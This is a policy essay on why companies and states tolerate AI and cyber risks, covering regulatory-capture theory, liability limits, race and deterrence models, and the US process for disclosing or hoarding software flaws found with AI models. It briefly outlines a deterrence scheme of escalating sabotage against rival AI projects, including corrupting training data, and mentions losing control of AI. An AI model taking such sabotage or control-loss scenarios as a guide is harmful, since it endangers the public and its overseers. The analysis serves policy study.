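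Bootleggers want a law that closes the bars without stopping people from drinking. Similarly, an AI company might gain from a licensing system that made powerful models expensive to launch, but lose from a rule that stopped everyone, including itself, from building them. It would need the danger to stay serious enough to justify the licences.

A company can profit from a rule that it has to obey. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant company gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its present output by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose that compulsory safety tests cost every AI company $10 million a year. That is 10 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $10 per customer for a company with one million. If some small companies leave the market and the yearly price rises by $1, the large company gains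 90 cents on every customer it keeps.

In a follow-up, *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) found that every company in an industry can sometimes profit from a rule that raises all their costs. Such a rule cuts output and raises prices, much as an agreement among the companies would if antitrust law allowed it. If AI companies all asked for the same slowdown, they might be trapped in a race, or they might expect the slowdown to raise their prices.

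Yandle has applied his theory to AI. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. He suspects a bootlegger's motive, because companies that help write the standards can end up protected by them. But he allows that Altman may have been altruistic ("who can know?"). The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance to state regulation of AI, makes a similar argument about AI safety laws and says that these alliances "need not be cynical". A company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rule against it. Companies' lobbying on specific bills is better evidence of their motives than their executives' testimony at hearings.

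Stigler overstated his thesis, which ProMarket lists as the first weakness of his article. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requirements that new drugs be safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, but large drug makers can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also led many small banks to close. So a safety rule that favours big AI companies may still be worth having, and it doesn't show that those companies want the danger to last, just as Stigler's railways didn't want the roads damaged.

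### Harm that somebody else pays for

Some actors will keep a danger going even when no rival or regulator is involved. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace imagines someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and cares about this, but hires the AI lawyer anyway because one more customer makes so little difference that saving $9,900 matters more.

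Grace also imagines a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, who sees a 1% chance that it threatens humanity. If she values humanity's future at ten times her career, avoiding that risk is worth a tenth of her career to her. Calling off the project would hurt her more than that, so she goes ahead.

The clients could still face a coordination problem, because each might vote for a ban that applied to all of them. The developer can make its choice without anyone else's cooperation. Grace adds that competition further weakens the case for restraint, because others may take the same risk anyway.

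The law is supposed to correct this by making people pay for the harm they do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when they cannot pay. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. By the same logic, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage and spend too little on safety.

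In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care. An accident does damage *L* and happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as the company spends more. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A company that must pay for every accident, but owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* if it cares only about its average result. It therefore takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

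Courts can do better by holding only careless companies liable. A company that takes proper care then avoids liability altogether, instead of just being less likely to have to pay. Insurance can also help, but companies won't willingly insure against losses they would never have to pay, so lawmakers can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance also works badly if insurers can't see how careful a company is, which seems likely with AI models that even their developers poorly understand.

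Frontier developers are rich, but the same problem arises for the largest disasters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. In return, they would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The proposal gives up the threat of such lawsuits, which Shavell's model shows to be weak against very large harms, and relies instead on the private body to check how careful the developer is. It includes safeguards against lax oversight, without which a developer could bear even less of the harm than it does now.

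### One actor that fits both views

The same actor can want a binding limit in one setting and refuse it in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an actor runs an activity whose harm it can contain. The activity earns the actor 30 units and does 100 units of harm to society, 10 of which fall on the actor. The actor is therefore 20 units better off if it continues.

Separately, the actor's work carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost society 100,000, an expected cost of 1,000. The actor can lose at most 500, so its own expected loss is 5. Preventing the catastrophe would cost it 20, so it saves 15 in expectation by doing nothing.

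Left to itself, the actor keeps both dangers. If a binding limit ended the harmful activity and required the actor to prevent the catastrophe, the actor would lose 20 + 15 = 35. Everyone else would gain 90 from ending the activity and 995 from preventing the catastrophe.

Now suppose that the limit also binds a rival, and call the value of the rival's restraint to the actor *R*. The actor's payoffs, compared with a world in which both carry on, are:

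| | Rival holds back | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | *R* − 35 | −35 |
| **Actor carries on** | *R* | 0 |

The actor is 35 better off carrying on, whatever the rival does. Let *R* be the actor's gain if the rival stops. If *R* is 50, a limit on both would leave the actor 15 better off, so it signs, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. If *R* is 20, the limit would leave it 15 worse off, so it refuses, and there is a conflict of interest. The actor behaves the same way in both cases until somebody offers a limit.

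Suppose every rival is identical to the actor and does the actor as much damage as the actor does itself, which is 10 from the harmful activity and 5 from the chance of catastrophe. Each rival's restraint is then worth 15 to the actor. With two rivals, *R* is 30, below the threshold of 35, so the actor refuses the limit. With three, *R* is 45 and it signs. On these numbers, a coordination problem becomes more likely, and a conflict of interest less likely, as the number of rivals grows. *R* could also include relief from commercial or military pressure, which could push it above 35 even with only one rival.

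The actor prefers these two dangers in different senses. It profits from the activity that does the contained harm, but it gains nothing from the catastrophe and accepts the risk only because prevention costs 20 and is worth 5 to it. That makes the catastrophe easier to deal with. A limit that covered only the catastrophe would cost the actor 15 instead of 35. If the actor had more than 2,000 to lose, or thought the chance of catastrophe was above 4%, it would pay for prevention without any limit. An insurer covering the full damage would have to charge at least 1,000 if the actor took no precautions, so a law requiring such cover would give the actor a reason to spend the 20, provided it could show the insurer what it had done.

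Those who gain from the limit could also pay the actor 35 to sign and still be far better off. But there are many of them, and each would like the others to pay. Paying an actor to stop endangering people also looks a lot like protection money, and it could encourage others to become dangerous enough to be worth paying.

### What would count against the view

A gain from a danger is weak evidence about intent. A fire brigade's budget depends on fires, and very few firefighters are arsonists.

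It also matters who inside an organisation gains. At the NSA, a secret flaw helps the people who attack foreign networks and makes work for those who defend American ones. In the example above, one office might earn the 30 while another loses the 10, and the decision would depend on which had more say. Yandle thought that regulators try to avoid mistakes, difficult enforcement and angry legislators. An official may therefore go easy on a dangerous company just to avoid trouble. Yandle cites research that found the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of congressmen who sat on the committees that oversaw it.

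Control may also fail. The actor in the example carries on because it bears only 10 of the harm, and it would want to stop if it bore more than 30. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* cites past leaks of secrets as a sign that dangerous models could escape too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups are already using AI tools to help with cyber operations. As more groups do this, it becomes more likely that one of them will find a flaw that an agency is keeping for itself. An agency that understood this would have less reason to keep flaws secret as AI improves.

 

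A harder problem is that the view can explain almost any observation. A company that opposes a safety rule can be said to be protecting its profits, one that supports the rule to be burdening its rivals, and one that keeps quiet to be content with things as they are. Stigler's theory is open to this objection. He concedes that some regulation hurts the industry it governs, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but says the same theory explains those cases too. The LessWrong post has a similar weakness. Its author says that, without a leak or a high-level whistleblower, nobody can ever test whether the US security community's standards would stop it from building anti-aligned models. The suspicion could therefore be confirmed by a leak but not refuted by the lack of one.

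Narrower claims are easier to test. Stigler's, for example, would have failed if truck limits had turned out to have nothing to do with the interests of railways. Salop and colleagues offer a check to make before asking about motives. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring a company monopoly profits, that motive cannot explain the company's support for the rule. Passing the check proves little, because a rule can serve both the public and the company. Salop and colleagues also found little decisive evidence that companies' pursuit of profit was the only explanation for rules of this kind, including safety rules for food and drugs.

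The view would be less plausible for AI companies if one of them backed a binding limit that hurt it more than its rivals, and kept backing it when the limit was about to become law. Voluntary precautions are weaker evidence against the view, because a company can drop them when they become expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

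The claim that a security agency needs weak software would look wrong if the agency regularly reported flaws that it could have used and that nobody else seemed likely to find, and did so before any leak forced it to. One could also offer the agency a safer way to read the messages it gets by exploiting a flaw. If it accepted and had the flaw fixed, that would show it wanted the intelligence and had no interest in keeping the software insecure. If it accepted but still kept the flaw, its position would be much harder to defend.

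## The view that actors take the risk because they judge it worth taking

An actor may refuse a binding limit because it expects AI to do more good than harm, even if it does not fear its rivals or gain anything from the danger. In a May 2025 comment on Nate Sharpe's post *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett argued that this explains most of what looks like a race. He called the explanation "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that companies hold different beliefs about the facts and are not caught in a coordination problem.

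### Developers share the danger

Barnett points out that an AI that killed everyone would also kill its developer's engineers and investors, and make their billions of dollars in shares worthless. A factory that dumps waste in a river, by contrast, can leave the people downstream to deal with it. Barnett takes the main benefits of AI to be higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, which would spread far beyond the company that first developed it. A developer weighing its own gains and losses therefore already weighs much of what matters to everyone else.

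Critics reply that each racer counts only the risk it adds. Barnett accepts that a small lead can separate enormous profits from bankruptcy, and that progress would probably be slower without competition. But he doubts that competition makes the present pace much faster than is best for society. Some political measures, such as export controls, tariffs and perhaps future regulation, slow AI down. The politicians who impose them get the credit, while the delay harms the whole world. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a medical example that supports his case, although she uses it to show that societies can hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

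Barnett proposes a test. If AI laboratories truly wanted everyone to hold back and raced only because they felt compelled to, they would lobby for measures that slowed progress everywhere, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. When he wrote, he knew of no such lobbying, and he concluded that the laboratories may not want much slower development. (Some company heads have since endorsed a slower pace.)

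The test seriously challenges the coordination view, because lobbying is cheap compared with training a frontier model. It is much weaker support for Barnett's view over the suspicious view, because a company that profited from a danger it controlled would also stay silent or lobby only for rules that hurt its rivals.

### One benefit, two estimates

Barnett relies on a model by the Stanford economist Jones, who asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how long a society should run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but might end the world. Everyone gets the same benefit and faces the same risk of death, and a single planner decides, so the model includes no race between actors and no hidden gain for any of them.

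Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%. The expected loss, also as a share of annual consumption, is six times the chance of catastrophe that year.

- An actor who puts the chance at 1% compares a gain of 10% with an expected loss of 6%, and goes ahead.
- An actor who puts it at 2% compares the same gain with an expected loss of 12%, and stops at once.

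The break-even point is about 1.7%. Both actors are honest and care equally about everyone, yet they make opposite choices because their risk estimates differ by one percentage point. Jones says he made up both figures, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

The first actor eventually stops running the AI, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the actor stops after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, as in another version of the model, the actor stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. So two actors who agree about the danger can still accept different amounts of risk, because one of them cares more about getting richer.

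Barnett's argument is weakest where the gains from AI are shared unevenly, because private and public interests match only if the gains are spread about as widely as the danger. Suppose a developer's owners face the same risk of death as everyone else but gain the equivalent of 20% a year from the AI, while everyone else gains 10%. By the same arithmetic, the owners' break-even risk doubles to about 3.3%, so at a risk of 2% they would go ahead although the public would want to stop.

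Wealth, by contrast, makes the risk less worth taking. In the 40-year version, someone who consumes more than 55 times the average, or about $2.2 million a year, would refuse even a 1% annual risk in return for 10% growth. On these assumptions, a billionaire who still goes ahead must either think the risk is smaller or want something other than ordinary consumption, such as power or a longer life.

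### If the alternative is dying anyway

Jones finds that large risks become easier to justify if AI also extends life, because people then stand to gain life as well as lose it. Bostrom (2026) bases his case on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

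In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to one third.

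Besides launching AGI now or never, Bostrom considers delaying it, and works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best wait is short if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon drops, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Someone who reasoned this way could agree to a short pause but refuse a permanent ban.

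These results count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for separate work, and including them would make extinction far worse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. So developers' fear for their own lives is not enough to make them as careful as humanity would want.

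### Dangerous AI as a deterrent

Governments can argue that holding dangerous AI makes them safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another. They argue that AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command are increasingly essential to a country's strength. Carl Shulman, commenting on *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. He supports international agreements to reduce arsenals, but he would not want NATO to destroy all its warheads at once and leave itself open to extortion by Russia and China.

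Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to deter one another from rushing to superintelligence. If a state lost control of such an AI, every other state would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it finishes. A state that expects this should see no point in starting. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and describe increasingly severe steps:

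1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices to find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker threatens things unrelated to AI, or begins a wider conflict.

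For this to work, each side must know that the other is ready to act and be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help with this, and building data centres far from cities in case they are attacked. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each could still hurt the other.

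A weakness of the second step is that a victim may mistake sabotage for a bug, because training is unpredictable. That mistake makes an attack less likely to start a war, but an attack can't deter anyone if nobody notices it.

The first step depends on software flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a zero-day in Slack, a workplace messaging app, or in the iPhone is all a state needs to spy on most AI companies. An agency could therefore keep secret a flaw that endangers millions of phone users and sincerely say it was doing so to prevent a worse catastrophe. The suspicious view and the security argument both predict this decision and differ only in the reason for it.

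If states wanted these capabilities only to deter armed rivals, this would be a coordination problem again. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail both because nobody could verify it and because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". The second reason would still apply if inspections were perfect. A state could still argue for keeping the capabilities because terrorists or a future enemy might build such systems anyway, but that argument better supports keeping defences and the means of sabotage than keeping every weapon.

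Hendrycks and colleagues do not trust states to judge the risk well. They fear that officials afraid of falling behind could tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay near that figure and blame competition for pushing them away from it.

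### People who never agreed

Bostrom's patient chooses the operation for himself, but a developer chooses for everyone. Grace says AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. In *Full speed ahead*, a 58-year-old critic of Bostrom's paper complains that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anyone over the critic's chance of reaching 65.

Bostrom's argument suggests the reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. If every risk needed everyone's consent, nobody could decide to build superintelligence or to wait.

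The reply doesn't explain why a company should make the decision. People have very different amounts to lose. If successful AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left would gain by accepting any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. A legislature is at least accountable to both of them. But this objection doesn't refute the third view as an explanation of why developers act as they do, because people can sincerely believe a risk is worth taking even when they have no right to impose it.

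### Beliefs that suit the believer

A more damaging objection is that developers may believe the risk is small because they want it to be, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Sharpe conceded to Barnett that calling the situation a coordination problem wasn't quite accurate, and suggested instead that the rewards of AI give people strong reasons not to think too hard about its dangers. This is easier when the dangers are uncertain and perhaps far off. Barnett replied that people who want to slow AI have reasons to overlook its benefits, and that he saw no reason to assume one side was much more biased than the other.

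He is right that both sides can deceive themselves, but a low estimate can be worth billions of dollars to a developer's owners, and few advocates of caution have a comparable stake. Grace also reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. Given that estimate, she asks how anyone responsible could be confident that their own work is safe.

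Even without bias, the least worried developers would tend to set the pace. If a project is too dangerous to be worthwhile, and ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Barnett acknowledges the effect but says it can also work in reverse. If any of ten regulators could block a worthwhile project, and each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance of it being blocked would also be about 65%. A ban can later be lifted, while extinction is permanent, but lifting the ban would not bring back people who died waiting for the project's benefits.

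An executive who has persuaded himself that the risk is low isn't lying and doesn't intend the danger to continue, but he will resist a limit as firmly as someone knowingly protecting a profit. It would help to know whether people with the same information and no money at stake reach a similar estimate.

### What should happen when the evidence changes

If developers disagree mainly about facts, better evidence should change what they do. Grace observes that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because almost everyone can see it is a bad idea. She thinks good information could largely remove the need for a treaty on AI if building AI were clearly bad for whoever built it.

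She illustrates the intermediate cases with a game for two players. A player loses 1 by building AI. If anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that both players lose 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. If the rival holds back, a player expects 9 − 20*p* from building and 0 from holding back, so it builds if *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, the player expects −1 − 10*p* from building and −10 from holding back, so it builds if *p* is below 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player builds, whatever the other does.

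As evidence of danger grows, a company trapped in a race should become more willing to accept a limit that also binds its rivals, but it may carry on for as long as they do. A company that judged the risk worth taking should stop, even if its rivals don't, once it estimates that the risk outweighs the benefit to itself. An actor that gains from a controlled threat should change course only if the evidence suggests that it could lose control or bear more of the harm, and the evidence may even help it if its budget depends on fear.

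These differences can take a long time to show. In Jones's example, an actor whose estimate rises from 1% to 1.5% has no reason to stop, but one whose estimate reaches 2% should stop at once. Honest actors can also draw different conclusions from the same accident. If the accident is four times as likely when AI is very dangerous as when it isn't, an actor who thought there was a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous should raise that estimate to 31%. An actor who started at 1% should raise it only to 4%.

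An actor could make its position easier to test by saying in advance what would change its mind. Sharpe proposes that countries and companies agree now on warning signs that would justify a global pause. If an actor named such a sign, saw it appear and carried on, it could still blame its rivals, but it could no longer claim to be simply following its own judgement of the risk.

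## Do security agencies use the flaws that AI finds, or get them fixed?

US agencies do both, and outsiders can't tell how often they do each. The government has published its rules for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. Its only known public count of these decisions covers one year and leaves out the flaws it kept secret. AI models now find far more flaws, but the published rules still date from 2017.

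### How the government decides

The rules are in the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They apply to newly discovered zero-days:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either reporting it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
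3. If agencies disagree, they have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, approves the agreed recommendation or votes on the dispute. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.
5. If the board decides to report the flaw, the agency that found it tells the software maker, within seven business days if possible. If the board decides to keep it, it reconsiders the decision every year.

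An agency that sees someone else exploiting a flaw the agencies have kept secret must tell the secretariat immediately, and the agencies must start discussing the flaw again by the next business day.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sends people from both its spying and defensive sides. Software makers and hospitals are not represented on the board.

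Officials are supposed to report a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. They weigh the flaw's value to spies, police and the armed forces against how widely people use the software, how much depends on it and how bad an attack could be. They also consider how likely hostile actors are to find the flaw. The board can choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

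Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that there is no reliable formula for making these judgements. Even a software maker often can't tell which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

Some flaws never reach the board. The full list of exceptions is classified, but the charter mentions partner agreements and sensitive operations. According to Zero Day, one exception covers flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Sellers ask for these agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exception covers flaws that other buyers may already have. Those are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.

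### What the published figures show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records 39 flaws reported to software makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were flaws the board had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. The intelligence agencies don't collect information on how many of the 39 the makers fixed.

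Officials have said in the past that they report more than 90% of the flaws they review. If they reported exactly 90% of the new ones in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 and kept about three. At that rate, the board would have taken about three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released. That is possible, since the process had existed since 2010, but the board may have kept more than three a year. The 90% figure might also include flaws that agencies used for years before reporting them.

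The stockpile may still be smaller than people imagine. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked an audience at a hacker conference how many flaws the NSA was holding. Most guessed hundreds, but Healey argued that this was too high, Fortune (2016) reported. His argument predates AI models that can find flaws on their own.

The rules also matter only if agencies follow them. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA was the only agency that reviewed the flaws it knew about, and that it did so without the other agencies, even though the original charter required their involvement.

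### A kept flaw that escaped

A single flaw can do great harm. EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools it had obtained (Dark Reading, 2017). It published EternalBlue in April 2017.

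The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March. Many organisations hadn't installed the fix by May, when attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and operations. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which would mean that a hostile state attacked America's allies using a flaw the NSA had kept for spying.

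The NSA wrongly believed it could control EternalBlue. If it had reported the flaw five years earlier, far more computers would have had the fix by 2017, although WannaCry also hit organisations that had been slow to update. The government published its charter in November 2017, amid growing concern about hoarded flaws and lost hacking tools, according to The Washington Times (2017).

### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

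Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

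Glasswing has led to many repairs, but its members find flaws faster than they fix them. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that they had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by July. In April alone, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Microsoft's managers took Anthropic's warnings about the model seriously, whether or not those warnings were partly marketing. In mid-May, one manager told engineers that 31 May was "considered the day when the rest of the world will have caught up".

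There is less evidence about the NSA. Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations with access, and one source said the NSA was one of the others. Axios couldn't establish what the agency was using the model for. Other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. The NSA did not respond to questions.

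Some government use was defensive. For example, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reported tests on classified US systems. An agency has a strong reason to fix flaws in its own classified network, so these tests don't show what it would do about a flaw in software that its targets use.

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the NSA also used Mythos to attack. Semafor repeated the claim with the words "reportedly" and "apparently". Even if the report is right, "offensive use" could mean, for example, finding new flaws, which should go to the Equities Review Board, or planning attacks through flaws that are already public, which the board doesn't review. No public evidence shows whether the agency has kept secret any flaw that Mythos found. It would be surprising if it never did, since it was keeping some flaws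 secret long before it had AI to find them.

### What the June 2026 order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for fixing flaws, together with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. This clearinghouse became Gold Eagle.

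The order also told officials to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not let the government require licences or approval before release.

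The order sets no rules for what agencies do with the flaws they find during those 30 days. It doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or require agencies to pass flaws to the clearinghouse. It does provide for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements on the government's access, so a developer could try to negotiate a ban on using its model for attacks.

The 2017 charter should still apply, because it covers flaws however an agency finds them. But it also allows agreements with private partners to restrict what the government discloses. If an access agreement required secrecy about the flaws a model found as well as details of the model, an agency might argue that it couldn't report those flaws, and neither text settles whether that argument would hold.

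Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the memorandum as guidance on speeding up the use of AI for national security. National security work includes defending American networks, but for the NSA it also includes breaking into foreign ones.

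### Repair has moved faster than early access

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. In August, CISA and the Treasury added a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's standards then go into its existing system for telling software makers about flaws.

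Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. An agency with access to the incoming reports could in principle use a flaw while its maker worked on a fix, and the order contains no rule against this. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

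Less is known about early access. Officials had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. After Gold Eagle launched in July, National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* described the framework as still developing, and the government does not appear to have announced a finished version since. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said in June that he would watch how CISA used early access to get flaws fixed, calling this "a central oversight question" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

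In October the NSA publicly acted as a defender. Private researchers had used an OpenAI model to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, and reported them to its maintainers in August. Once a fix was ready, the NSA told organisations that couldn't install it immediately to take their websites offline, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The advice was useful, but the maintainers already knew about the flaws, so the NSA could no longer have kept them secret.

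### Keeping the models in American hands

The early-access scheme is voluntary, but in June 2026 the administration issued a directive barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Congressional Research Service, apparently referring to the same episode, says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

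A ban on foreigners reduces the number of possible attackers and leaves the capability with American agencies, as one would expect if the government wanted a threat it could control. But a government that feared only theft and misuse might issue the same ban. The ban also weakened defense, because foreign engineers maintain a lot of the software that Americans use.

In late June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that defenders had only months to fix flaws before adversaries had similar AI models. ProPublica calls the joint statement unusual. The alliance includes agencies that break into networks themselves, and they can no longer secretly use a flaw once defenders repair it. The warning is therefore some evidence that they want widespread repairs, but it is weak, because an agency can urge everyone to fix the flaws they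 know about while keeping a few that nobody else has found.

### Does a secret flaw still have value?

Several people using AI can find the same flaw within weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security researcher who reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet. One flaw in a shop is weak evidence about the flaws that spies value, but Che, in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, expects zero-days in general to go from scarce to abundant.

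Suppose a kept flaw gives the government intelligence worth 10 a year, and the country would lose 50 if someone else found and used it (both values are invented). Keeping the flaw for another year is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is below 20%. A 2017 RAND study, which Zero Day cites, found that one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new software version removed them. If the chance of discovery is one in seven each year, the expected loss is about 7 and the government should keep the flaw. If AI raises the chance to 40%, the expected loss is 20 and the government should report it.

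At 40%, an agency that counted only a fifth of the country's loss would still keep the flaw secret, because it would be weighing a gain of 10 against a loss of 4. The result therefore depends on who decides, which is the best argument for a board that includes agencies responsible for defence.

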